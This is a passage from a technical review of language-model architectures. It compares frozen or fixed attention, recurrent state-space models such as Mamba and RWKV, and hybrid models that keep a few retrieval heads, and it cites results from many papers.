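- **Frozen-MLP** keeps its feed-forward layers at their random starting values and trains attention normally.

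A MixiT layer computes

$$\mathrm{Mix}(h)=W_V\,h\,\big(I+M-\bar M\big)$$

The columns of $h$ are the tokens' vectors, $W_V$ is trained, $M$ is the frozen random matrix, and $\bar M$ is $M$ with each entry replaced by the average of its column. The weights for each token therefore sum to one, as in ordinary attention, though some can be negative. MixiT has no queries or keys for RoPE to rotate, so it uses learned positional encodings.

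In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of up to 30 key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and has to give that key's value. (These keys are tokens, unlike the key vectors inside an attention head.) The k-hop task chains such lookups. Each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after it. In "a d c a d a", one hop from the final "a" gives "d", and a second gives "c".

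The table shows the loss for the two language-modelling rows and the percentage of correct answers for the others. Dong and colleagues did not report Frozen-MLP's results on most tasks.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100 | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| k-hop | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Wikipedia text (loss) | 2.78 | n/a | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (loss) | 3.05 | n/a | 3.16 | 4.08 |
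| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | n/a | 100 | 100 |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80 | n/a | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55 | n/a | 90.86 | 92.56 |

MixiT fails at retrieval. It was right slightly less often than if it had picked one of the listed values at random, which would be right about 13 per cent of the time because the number of pairs varied evenly from 1 to 30. MixiT does well when the relevant tokens are always in the same places, as in addition, or when the overall mix of words is enough, as in judging a review.

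Frozen-QK's language-modelling loss is 0.11 nats above the standard model's on web text and 0.29 on Wikipedia text. Dong and colleagues call this competitive, which is generous given that GPT-2 XL and the next smaller GPT-2 differ by 0.144 nats. MixiT's loss is about 1 nat above the standard model's on both datasets. Most of that gap disappears in Frozen-QK, where the attention weights depend on the text, even though its matching rule is random. MixiT also lacks RoPE and the softmax, which may account for some of its disadvantage.

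Frozen-QK processed training text 24 per cent faster than the standard model. Dong and colleagues did not test whether using the saved time to train on more text would close the gap.

### How random queries and keys can find a match

Transformers usually solve the retrieval task with an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the list contains key 83 followed by value 256, and ends with 83. In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the previous one, so the vector for 256 records that 83 came before it. In the second layer, the query from the final 83 matches this record, and the induction head copies 256 to the output. Dong and colleagues found this attention pattern in a trained Frozen-QK model.

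This is possible because the trained embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward layers can learn to produce vectors that suit the random query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Let $w_a$ be the vector that records "token $a$ came before me", and let $u_a$ be the part of $a$'s own vector that the head uses for its search. Leaving RoPE aside, the two match strongly if

$$W_Q\,u_a=W_K\,w_a$$

In the retrieval models, this is a set of 256 equations with 1,024 unknowns, so a solution almost always exists for a random $W_Q$. The keys for different tokens are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{256}\approx0.06$, so the query for $a$ matches the others poorly. Frozen-QK therefore learns which tokens should match, but stores this information outside the query and key matrices. MixiT cannot do this because its mixing weights don't depend on the tokens' vectors.

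Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that learning the embeddings alone can be enough. They study transformers made only of attention layers, with all internal matrices frozen at random values. If the vectors are long enough, a suitable embedding makes such a model compute exactly what any given smaller transformer computes. But the length their proof requires grows roughly as $H^L$ for $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers. With two heads and three layers, their experiments used vectors of 1,024 numbers, where a normal design would have 56. For the 12 heads and 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, $H^L$ is almost 9 trillion. Frozen-QK probably doesn't need such long vectors, since its value matrices and feed-forward layers can reshape the vectors in every layer.

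Training also may not find a suitable embedding even when one provably exists. Liu and colleagues trained only the embeddings and output matrices of random models on the k-hop task. With attention layers alone, accuracy on two hops was 30.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Adding residual connections and LayerNorm raised it to 85.7 per cent, and accuracy for one to four hops was then between 86 and 96 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of the attention-only models to the difficulty of training.

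### Memorization depends less on content-based mixing

Dong and colleagues also had small models memorize 262,144 random key-value pairs. Each value was one of 512 numbers, so it held 9 bits of information. Freezing part of a model leaves fewer trainable parameters to store the pairs. Dividing the bits the model recalls by its trainable parameters adjusts for this.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
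|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69 | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67 | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19 | 394,880 | 1.13 |

One passage in the paper attributes the 1.13 bits to Frozen-QK, but the arithmetic supports the table. Multiplying 19% of 262,144 values by 9 bits each and dividing by 394,880 parameters gives 1.13 bits per parameter.

Frozen-QK barely outperforms MixiT here, so mixing that depends on the text adds little to memorization when the matching rule is random. Training the query and key matrices as well raises accuracy from 69 to 100 per cent, although they make up only 8 per cent of the standard model's parameters. The standard model recalled every pair, so it may have had capacity to spare.

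### Earlier models with fixed mixing

Dowdell and Zhang (2019), in *Is Attention All What You Need?*, had already replaced content-based attention with convolution, which combines nearby tokens using weights that depend only on distance. In a small language model, the loss was 1.533 with their best convolution, 1.519 with attention, and 1.487 with both.

In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) gave each head a table of attention scores that was the same for every text. English-German translation scored 27.67 BLEU with ordinary attention, 27.27 when training could adjust the table and 23.89 with a frozen random table. Perplexity on a collection of separate English sentences was 38.2 with ordinary attention, 40.6 with the trained table and 50.5 with the frozen one. A fixed pattern can therefore work fairly well on short texts if it is learned. The translation models kept their ordinary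 encoder-decoder attention, which in most cases Tay and colleagues could not replace with simpler versions.

The trained tables did much worse on tasks that require comparing two sentences. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 59.2 per cent, while on film-review sentiment it fell only from 92.2 to 91.2. No single table suits every pair of sentences, because the words that need comparing differ from pair to pair.

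In *FNet*, Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) replaced the attention layers of a BERT-like model with a Fourier transform, which has no trainable weights. It multiplies all the tokens' vectors by fixed waves and adds up the results. The table gives scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on two of its tasks.

| How tokens mix | GLUE average | Sentiment | Sentence inference |
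|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 83.3 | 93 | 84 |
| Learned matrices, same for every text | 77.0 | 94 | 74 |
| Fourier transform | 76.7 | 95 | 72 |
| Fourier transform, attention in last two layers | 80.6 | 94 | 78 |
| Random matrices | 56.6 | 76 | 51 |
| No mixing | 49.3 | 48 | 34 |

The Fourier model trained 80 per cent faster on GPUs and matched attention on sentiment, but scored 12 points lower on sentence inference. A preliminary experiment in *WNet* (2026) helps explain why sentiment is a weak test. A model in which each token received information from only one other token matched BERT on sentiment (80.2 per cent to 79.7) but trailed it on inference (49.6 to 54.4).

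MLP-Mixer, a 2021 image model, mixes patches of a picture with learned weights that are the same for every picture. Lee-Thorp and colleagues note that it lost little accuracy in image classification, and Tay and colleagues point out that their own trained tables closely resemble this design. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) introduced gMLP, which also mixes with fixed learned weights but then multiplies the result by other features of the input. gMLP matched attention on image classification and on BERT's training task of filling in hidden words. Because the multiplication lets the output depend on combinations of tokens, gMLP isn't a pure test of fixed mixing.

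### Freezing whole layers in translation

Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze larger parts of a Turkish-English translation model at random values. The frozen attention parameters included the value and output matrices as well as the queries and keys. The fully trained model had 213 million parameters and scored 24.3 BLEU. The score was 22.3 with attention frozen, 23.2 with the feed-forward layers frozen and 22.6 with the embeddings frozen. It fell to 4.4 with both attention and the feed-forward layers frozen, so training either one can largely compensate for freezing the other, but training the embeddings alone cannot compensate for freezing both.

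Smaller models compensate less well for frozen attention. Freezing it lowered the score by 3.4 points in a model with 63 million parameters, compared with 2.0 in the larger model. Which parts are more harmful to freeze also depends on their size. When Bogoychev made the large model's query and key matrices eight times smaller, freezing attention did less harm than freezing the feed-forward layers.

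Freezing attention also slowed learning. The large model needed 23 passes through the data with attention frozen and 19 when it was trained. Training the attention layer therefore speeds up learning and improves the final translations, but the layers around it can still use a random one.

### Fixed patterns in larger language models

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained models with about 500 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. One version computes its queries and keys from the same random vectors for every text, so its attention pattern never changes with the input, though training can still shape it. Another computes its queries and keys from the embeddings of the words in the text, which carry no information about context. The table compares both with standard attention and with a model that doesn't mix tokens at all. Guessing would score 39.9 per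 cent on the multiple-choice tests.

| Source of attention weights | Multiple-choice average (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in context (standard) | 51.9 | 22.9 | 38.1 |
| Words without context | 49.4 | 3.3 | 79.9 |
| Same pattern for every text | 48.0 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| No mixing | 40.0 | 0.0 | 993.5 |

A fixed attention pattern is nearly good enough by the multiple-choice average, but not by perplexity or last-word prediction on LAMBADA. Letting the attention weights depend on the words helps surprisingly little if the words' context is missing. This may be because induction heads need keys that record which token came before, which a word's embedding doesn't contain. When Xue and colleagues used standard attention in every second layer, the model with a fixed pattern in the remaining layers recovered to 22.0 per cent on LAMBADA and a perplexity of 39.3.

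Some heads barely need to respond to the text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters halfway, then took the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least between texts and fixed each one at its average pattern. After the rest of training, perplexity was 0.77 per cent higher than in a normal model, an increase in loss of less than 0.01 nats. In a model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 0.51 per cent higher.

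Timing matters, as it does when removing RoPE. Fixing the same share of heads after training raised perplexity by 8.2 per cent, because the other parts had no chance to adapt. The choice of heads also matters. Fixing the least variable half midway through training raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for a random half. Removing the least variable heads instead of fixing them raised it by 3.0 per cent, so even a fixed pattern helps.

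These experiments are strong evidence that retrieval and good language modelling need at least some heads whose mixing depends on the text. The evidence that learned queries and keys matter less is weaker. In the models tested, using random query and key matrices hurt performance much less than removing content-dependent mixing, but Dong and colleagues' language models had at most 12 layers and processed only 256 tokens at a time. In their retrieval task, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists grew, so learned matching may matter more in models that have to search long texts.

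## Can a language model do without attention?

Fixed mixing patterns make a language model much worse, but a recurrent layer, like attention, can mix tokens in a way that depends on the text. It processes the tokens in order and summarizes them in a state of fixed size, and each token influences how much of the old state is kept. Models without any attention now predict ordinary text about as well as transformers of similar size. They are still worse at retrieving information from their context, because a recurrent layer has to compress the text before the question appears.

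### How a recurrent layer carries the past

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is the best known of the state-space models, a family of recurrent designs borrowed from control theory. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of its successor Mamba-2 as

$$\alpha_t=e^{\Delta_t A_t},\qquad h_t=\alpha_t\,h_{t-1}+(\Delta_t x_t)\,B_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\cdot h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is one entry of the layer's input at token $t$, the vector $h_t$ is the state kept for that entry, and $y_t$ is the output. The vector $B_t$ sets where in the state the layer writes, and $C_t$ sets what it reads. Because $A_t$ is negative, $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so the old state's contribution shrinks with each token.

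The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ from the current token, so the gating depends on the input. Suppose $A_t=-1$. A token with $\Delta_t=0.01$ keeps 99 per cent of the old state and adds very little, so 37 per cent of the original state remains after 100 such tokens. A token with $\Delta_t=2$ keeps only 14 per cent and adds much more of its own content. The layer can therefore learn to ignore filler words and to clear its state when the topic changes.

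Linear attention reaches a similar update from the attention formula. It replaces the exponential $\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$ with a product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed or learned function. The query then no longer sits inside the exponential and can move outside the sum over earlier tokens:

$$\sum_{j\le i}\big(\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}\Big)\phi(q_i)=S_i\,\phi(q_i)$$

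The matrix $S_i$ is a running sum of key-value products. At each token the layer computes $S_i=S_{i-1}+v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$ and can then discard $k_i$ and $v_i$. A second running sum, of the keys alone, gives the denominator that makes the weights add up to one. Lahoti and colleagues point out that Mamba-2 does the same calculation with fading added, since $B_t$ acts as a key, $C_t$ as a query and $x_t$ as a value.

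This memory can fail even in a small example. Suppose the keys have two entries and $\phi$ leaves them unchanged. The layer stores value $v_1$ under the key $(1,0)$ and $v_2$ under $(0,1)$. The query $(1,0)$ returns exactly $v_1$, because the two keys are at right angles. A third key can't be at right angles to both. If the layer also stores $v_3$ under $(0.6,0.8)$, the query $(1,0)$ returns $v_1+0.6\,v_3$ instead of $v_1$.

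Newer layers correct part of this error with the delta rule, which first reads what the state already holds under the new key and writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

With $\beta_t=1$ and a key of length 1, querying with the newest key always returns its value exactly. But in the example, the query $(1,0)$ returns $0.64\,v_1-0.48\,v_2+0.6\,v_3$, so adding a new pair still distorts what is retrieved for older ones. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule from DeltaNet through Gated DeltaNet, which adds fading, to the KDA layers of the hybrid model Kimi Linear.

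### A growing cache and a fixed state

A transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token in a cache, so nothing is lost, but the cache grows with the text. A recurrent model's memory stays the same size however long the text is. RWKV, an open project that develops attention-free language models, released a 7.2-billion-parameter model in August 2026. It has 32 layers with 64 heads each, and every head keeps a 64-by-64 matrix, so these matrices hold about 8.4 million numbers in total.

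A transformer with the same number of layers, the same width, and separate keys and values for every head would store $2\times4{,}096\times32=262{,}144$ numbers per token. Its cache would outgrow the RWKV model's state after 32 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the length on which RWKV trained the model, the cache would be 512 times as large as the state. Many newer transformers share keys and values between heads, which makes the cache several times smaller, but it still grows with each token.

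### How many pairs fit into a state?

Suppose a model reads a list of $n$ keys, each with a random value that is one of $V$ possibilities, and only then learns which key to look up. There are $V^n$ possible lists of values. If two of them left the model in the same state, it would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong. A state of $b$ bits can take only $2^b$ forms, so

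$$V^n\le 2^b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\le\frac{b}{\log_2V}$$

The table applies this to a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers and to the RWKV model's state, counted at 16 bits per number.

| Each value is | Bits per value | Pairs in 1,000 numbers | Pairs in the RWKV state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 3.32 | 9,633 | 40.4 million |
| One of 50,000 tokens | 15.6 | 2,050 | 8.6 million |
| A ten-digit phone number | 33.2 | 963 | 4.0 million |

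The limit applies to any recurrent layer, whatever its update rule. It is lower if the model must also recognize keys that weren't in the list. With 50,000 possible keys and tokens as values, the smaller state could then hold just over 1,400 pairs.

By the count, however, a model of this size can store far more than any normal text requires. The practical difficulty is in how the layer writes and reads. One head's matrix could store about 4,200 token values by the count, but its keys have only 64 entries, so at most 64 keys can be at right angles to each other. With 65 random keys, the interference from the other pairs is on average already as large as the value being retrieved. The model can spread pairs over many heads and layers and can tolerate some noise, but it would have to learn to do so.

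### Copying a text

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turns the same argument into a theorem about copying. A recurrent model reads a random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ and then has to repeat it. The state it reaches determines its output, so a model with $|\mathcal S|$ possible states can repeat at most $|\mathcal S|$ of the $D^L$ strings. Its error rate is therefore at least $1-|\mathcal S|/D^L$.

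They also proved that a transformer with two blocks can copy very long strings. It finds the earlier occurrence of the last $n$ symbols and outputs the symbol that followed, as an induction head does with a single token. Copying fails only if some sequence of $n$ symbols occurs twice. For a random string of length $L$ drawn from $D$ symbols, the probability of this is below $L^2/D^n$. For 300 random letters and $n=5$, that is less than 0.8 per cent.

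The gap appeared in training well before the recurrent models reached the limit of their memory. Transformers with about 160 million parameters learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth of the examples that Mamba models of similar size needed. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, a transformer with a suitable positional encoding copied strings of 1,000 letters nearly perfectly, while Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer than those it had trained on. That transformer's accuracy began to drop when Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences of five or more letters, so it seems to have learned roughly the lookup in the proof.

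Jelassi and colleagues then tested models that others had trained on the Pile. They showed each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy phone numbers take only about 2,300 bits, so Mamba had more than enough room to store them. The Mamba models even had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size.

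Recurrent models did well when the question came first. When the key was at the start of the input, Mamba found the matching entry even in strings much longer than those in training, because it only had to store the key and detect when it appeared again.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) offers more evidence that learning is part of the problem. Small transformers solve its task of finding and copying a matching vector, while recurrent and convolutional models of the same size stop improving at a much higher loss, even with 30 times as many training steps.

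### Where the gap lies in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the Pile to find out how much poor recall matters for normal text. Most of the models without attention were gated convolutions, which multiply the result of a convolution, entry by entry, by another function of the input. An early version of RWKV also belongs to this group because it can be rewritten as a gated convolution.

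Attention had the lowest perplexity at every size. Its lead over the best gated convolution was 2.14 points with 70 million parameters, 0.59 with about 160 million and 0.35 with about 360 million. Arora and colleagues then separated out recall tokens, which a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the text. A recall token completed a pair of tokens that was rare in the training data but had already occurred in the text, such as "Rice" when "Tim Rice" appears a second time. These made up 6.4 per cent of all tokens. The table gives perplexities.

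| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV (early version) | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| Attention | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV (early version) | 351 million | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

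The smaller Hyena's loss on recall tokens is $\ln(5.00/2.16)=0.84$ nats higher than the attention model's. Recall tokens are 6.4% of all tokens, so this adds $0.84\times0.064=0.054$ nats to Hyena's average loss, which is the whole difference between the two models. Hyena is slightly better on the other tokens.

Recall tokens accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average, but as low as 40 per cent for convolutions without gates. The average may be a little high, since the paper lists 98 per cent for the larger Hyena but the perplexities it reports imply only about two thirds. Extra size didn't make up for the weakness on recall tokens. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on them, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

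Earlier designers had missed this because their artificial tests were too easy. Each text had one question, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, and a convolution's weights can't adapt to the distance. Arora and colleagues show that a gated convolution, unlike attention, needs longer vectors as the text grows.

Mamba's gating depends on the input, so it should do better, and it does on perplexity. A follow-up paper, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), compared Mamba with a transformer, both with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. Mamba generated text 26 times as fast. The last three rows are tests of finding facts in web pages (SWDE), regulatory documents (FDA) and encyclopedia paragraphs (SQuAD).

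| Measure | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 7.26 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.96 |
| Common-sense tests (%) | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| SWDE | 42.0 | 25.9 |
| FDA | 73.2 | 12.9 |
| SQuAD | 36.2 | 28.2 |

If recall tokens are as common in this test as in the earlier one, they account for only about a quarter of Mamba's gap in perplexity. In that case, the 82 per cent figure applies to the gated convolutions of 2023, not to recurrent models in general. Perplexity is also a poor measure of retrieval. Mamba's loss is only 0.03 nats higher than the transformer's, but on FDA it finds about a sixth as many of the facts.

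### Larger states and a second reading

Enlarging the state can improve recall. The follow-up proves that the number of bits a recurrent model needs for such lookups grows in proportion to the length of the text. It also reports training several kinds of model with states of different sizes, and within each kind a larger state nearly always meant better recall. A design named Based, which combines linear attention with a 64-token sliding window, beat Mamba by an average of 6.2 points across SWDE, FDA and SQuAD but was still about 22 points behind the transformer.

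Another remedy is to repeat both the document and the question in the prompt, as Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) did in *Just read twice*. On the second pass, the model has already processed the question and can keep only the relevant parts of the document. The method raised the scores of 16 recurrent models by 11.0 points on average over six retrieval and question-answering tasks. The table gives the average scores of some of these models and of a transformer.

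| Model | Training tokens | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.3B | 50 billion | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Mamba, 1.3B | 50 billion | 34.7 | 46.5 |
| Based, 1.3B | 50 billion | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba, 2.8B | 300 billion | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 300 billion | 48.9 | 58.8 |

Mamba performs almost as well after reading the text twice as a transformer does after reading it once. But a second reading also improves the transformer's score by 10 points, so the gap shrinks only from 13.1 points when both read once to 11.3 when both read twice. A second reading takes little computing time for a recurrent model, because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Comparing Mamba's two readings with a transformer's one is therefore fair if the concern is computing time.

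Mamba-2 scores about 6 points higher than Mamba at nearly the same size and with the same amount of training. It has a much larger state, though its layers also differ in other ways. But it needed twice the parameters and six times the training text to score slightly higher than the transformer.

### How far attention-free models have come

In 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon Mamba, a pure Mamba model with 7.3 billion parameters, on 5.8 trillion tokens. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model averaged 64.1 on six common benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. On six harder benchmarks, it averaged 15.0 and Llama 13.8. Its lead on the harder set comes entirely from a test of following instructions, which the developers had prepared it for by adding some instruction data at the end of training. On the other five,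 Llama averaged 14.0 and Falcon Mamba 11.4.

The report concludes that good data and training matter more than architecture and can offset Mamba's weaknesses. These benchmarks can't show whether this is true, because most use short prompts and none tests exact retrieval from a long text.

The RWKV project has since produced stronger models. It reports that its 13.3-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model scores 6.843 on a test of how well models compress recently published text, which amounts to measuring their loss, so lower is better. Qwen3-14B, a transformer, scores almost the same, at 6.845. RWKV-7 does better on fiction, news and Wikipedia, while Qwen3 does better on scientific papers and program code. RWKV-7 also answers 76.5 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for Falcon Mamba, and solves 92.3 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems.

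RWKV's retrieval results are for an older model, RWKV-6, with 7 billion parameters. RWKV-6 found a single hidden item about as reliably as Llama 2 7B, a transformer. On three increasingly difficult tests with several similar items in the text, it scored 48, 8 and 1 per cent, while Llama 2 scored 100, 84 and 60. Yet RWKV-6 did better than Llama 2 in all six categories of LongBench. The two models had different training data, but the contrast suggests that many practical tasks with long documents don't depend on exact lookup.

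Lahoti and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison. They trained a transformer and several recurrent models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The best version of Mamba-3 had a perplexity of 10.24, compared with 10.51 for the transformer, and averaged 57.6 per cent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 55.4. It was well behind on retrieval, scoring 36.3 against 48.9 on SWDE and 29.3 against 58.4 on FDA. At twice the training length, the transformer, which uses RoPE, failed every hidden-item test, while a simpler version of Mamba-3 found the item 88 per cent of the time in the easiest test. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use recurrent layers mostly in hybrid models.

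Better language modelling doesn't reliably bring better recall. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), a small model with an unusual form of attention had a lower loss after training on five times as much text, but its recall of earlier word pairs got worse at every distance. In the same experiments, a recurrent Gated DeltaNet's recall declined sharply with distance, while an ordinary transformer's stayed high.

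A model can also learn with attention and then work without it. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, trained a Mamba model to imitate Pythia-1B, a transformer. They first replaced the transformer's attention with linear attention, then turned the result into a form of Mamba. The final model has no attention and a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original, a difference of 0.011 nats. Some gaps remained on other tasks. Manifest AI's attention-free *Brumby-14B* started from the trained weights of Qwen3-14B. According to its model card, *Brumby-14b-base*, it scores 0.88 on GSM8K, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-14B, and 0.89 on the ARC science questions, compared with 0.94.

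The strongest open models have kept some attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and compared 11 of the best open-weight models. Designs varied widely, and many combined attention with recurrent layers, but the leading models still retrieved individual tokens directly.

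## How much attention must a model keep?

Hybrid models keep some attention because recurrent layers, with their fixed-size state, are poor at exact lookup. In small models, a few heads do most of this lookup. A model may need more heads when texts are long or when a task requires several lookups in a row.

### A lookup in two steps

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced retrieval to pairs of heads that they call gather-and-aggregate heads. In one test, the model reads a list with one entry per line, such as "present:50" and "scallops:84", and then has to give the value of "scallops".

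The gather head works within each line. At the line break after "scallops:84", it attends to that line's tokens and so collects the key and the value in one vector. In a later layer, the aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks. It puts most weight on the one whose vector matches "scallops" and passes 84 on to the output. An induction head also relies on an earlier head, but the earlier one records only the previous token, whereas a gather head summarizes a whole line.

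Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU require the same kind of lookup, because the model has to find the letter that belongs to the right answer. Bick and colleagues cut the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two, a gather head and an aggregate head. The reduced model scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. It scored 24.4 per cent without the gather head and 25.6 per cent without the aggregate head, about the same as guessing. Its average on six tests of knowledge and common sense that don't ask for a letter was 39 per cent in all three cases.

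The intact model depends much less on these two heads, because other heads can do similar work. On lists of 20 pairs, removing the gather head lowered its accuracy from 85.6 to 76 per cent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 per cent.

Recurrent models learn the same two steps but perform them less precisely, because their mixing weights change too smoothly between tokens to single out a line break. In a hybrid, attention takes over the second step. Zamba2-7B, for example, has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating, its MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while its knowledge score stayed at about 70.

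They also built a recurrent copy of Llama-3.1-8B by training each layer separately to imitate the matching layer of the original. The copy scored 33 per cent on MMLU, and the original scored 67. Putting back one attention head raised the copy's score to 44 per cent, and adding a second head from the same layer raised it to 50.

### Keeping ten heads out of 512

If retrieval depends on so few heads, one could keep those and make the rest of the model recurrent. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads. Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Their procedure has four steps:

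- Set the output of each head to zero in turn and measure how much accuracy drops on key-value lists. Rank the heads by this drop.
- Keep the heads at the top of the ranking, with their trained weights.
- Replace every other head with a recurrent head, a variant of Mamba-2. Rescale the outputs of the remaining attention heads so that their mean and spread match those of the recurrent heads.
- Train each altered layer to match the output of the original layer, then train the whole model to match the original's next-token probabilities. This takes 12 billion tokens in total.

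The table shows results for different numbers of attention heads. The first results column gives the average score on six knowledge tests, and the second gives the average on five retrieval-heavy tests, both as a percentage of the original model's average. The other columns give accuracy on four of the five retrieval-heavy tests.

| Attention heads kept | Knowledge | Retrieval-heavy | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Key-value lists |
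|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 512, same distillation | 103.0 | 98.2 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 75.3 | 99.4 |
| 512, original model | 100 | 100 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 |

A model with no attention heads keeps all its performance on knowledge tests but only about half on retrieval-heavy tests. With ten heads, 2 per cent of the total, it keeps 95 per cent of its retrieval performance. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten of 336 heads were enough to keep 96 per cent.

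Bick and colleagues replaced the other 502 heads with recurrent ones and trained the replacements to do as much of the same work as possible. Every version in the table therefore has 512 units that move information between tokens, so the results don't show that a transformer can work with 2 per cent of its heads. Deleting heads without replacing them does far more damage. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity almost tripled when Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of its heads without retraining.

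The average for retrieval-heavy tests also depends strongly on the key-value list test, which Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. Without that test, the model with no attention keeps 66 per cent of the original's performance, and the model with ten heads keeps 93 per cent. On MMLU, the model with ten heads keeps about four fifths of the original's margin over guessing. Its mathematics score is slightly higher than the original's, probably because half of the distillation text was mathematical. The transformer given the same distillation also improved on that test.

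The choice of heads matters more than their number. Hybrids that kept four whole attention layers (128 heads) recovered 89 to 98 per cent of retrieval performance, depending on which layers they kept. The worst of these hybrids performed worse than the model with ten selected heads.

When attention handles retrieval, the recurrent heads can also have a smaller state. Bick and colleagues kept 20 attention heads and reduced the state size from 64 to 8, which lowered retrieval performance from 95.8 to 90.0 per cent. Reducing it to 4 lowered performance to 81.0 per cent. They report that a retrieval-aware hybrid needs 11 megabytes of memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 134 for the original model and 36 for a hybrid with a quarter of the attention layers. But that 11-megabyte figure is for a state size of 8, and the model that recovered 95 per cent had the full-size state. By the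 same formula, that model would need about 14.5 megabytes, about a ninth of what the original needs.

### Longer texts need more attention

Ten heads may not be enough for harder retrieval. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted two transformers with 3 billion parameters into hybrids that kept full attention in as few as one layer or as many as all but one. As more full-attention layers remained, performance on the long texts of RULER rose steadily, while common-sense scores hardly changed.

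To choose the layers, they made the whole model recurrent, then restored one attention layer at a time and measured how much closer this brought the model's predictions to the original's. The table shows RULER scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two other model sizes.

| Model | Original | A third of attention layers kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.874 | 0.695 | 0.541 |
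| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.945 | 0.911 | 0.858 |

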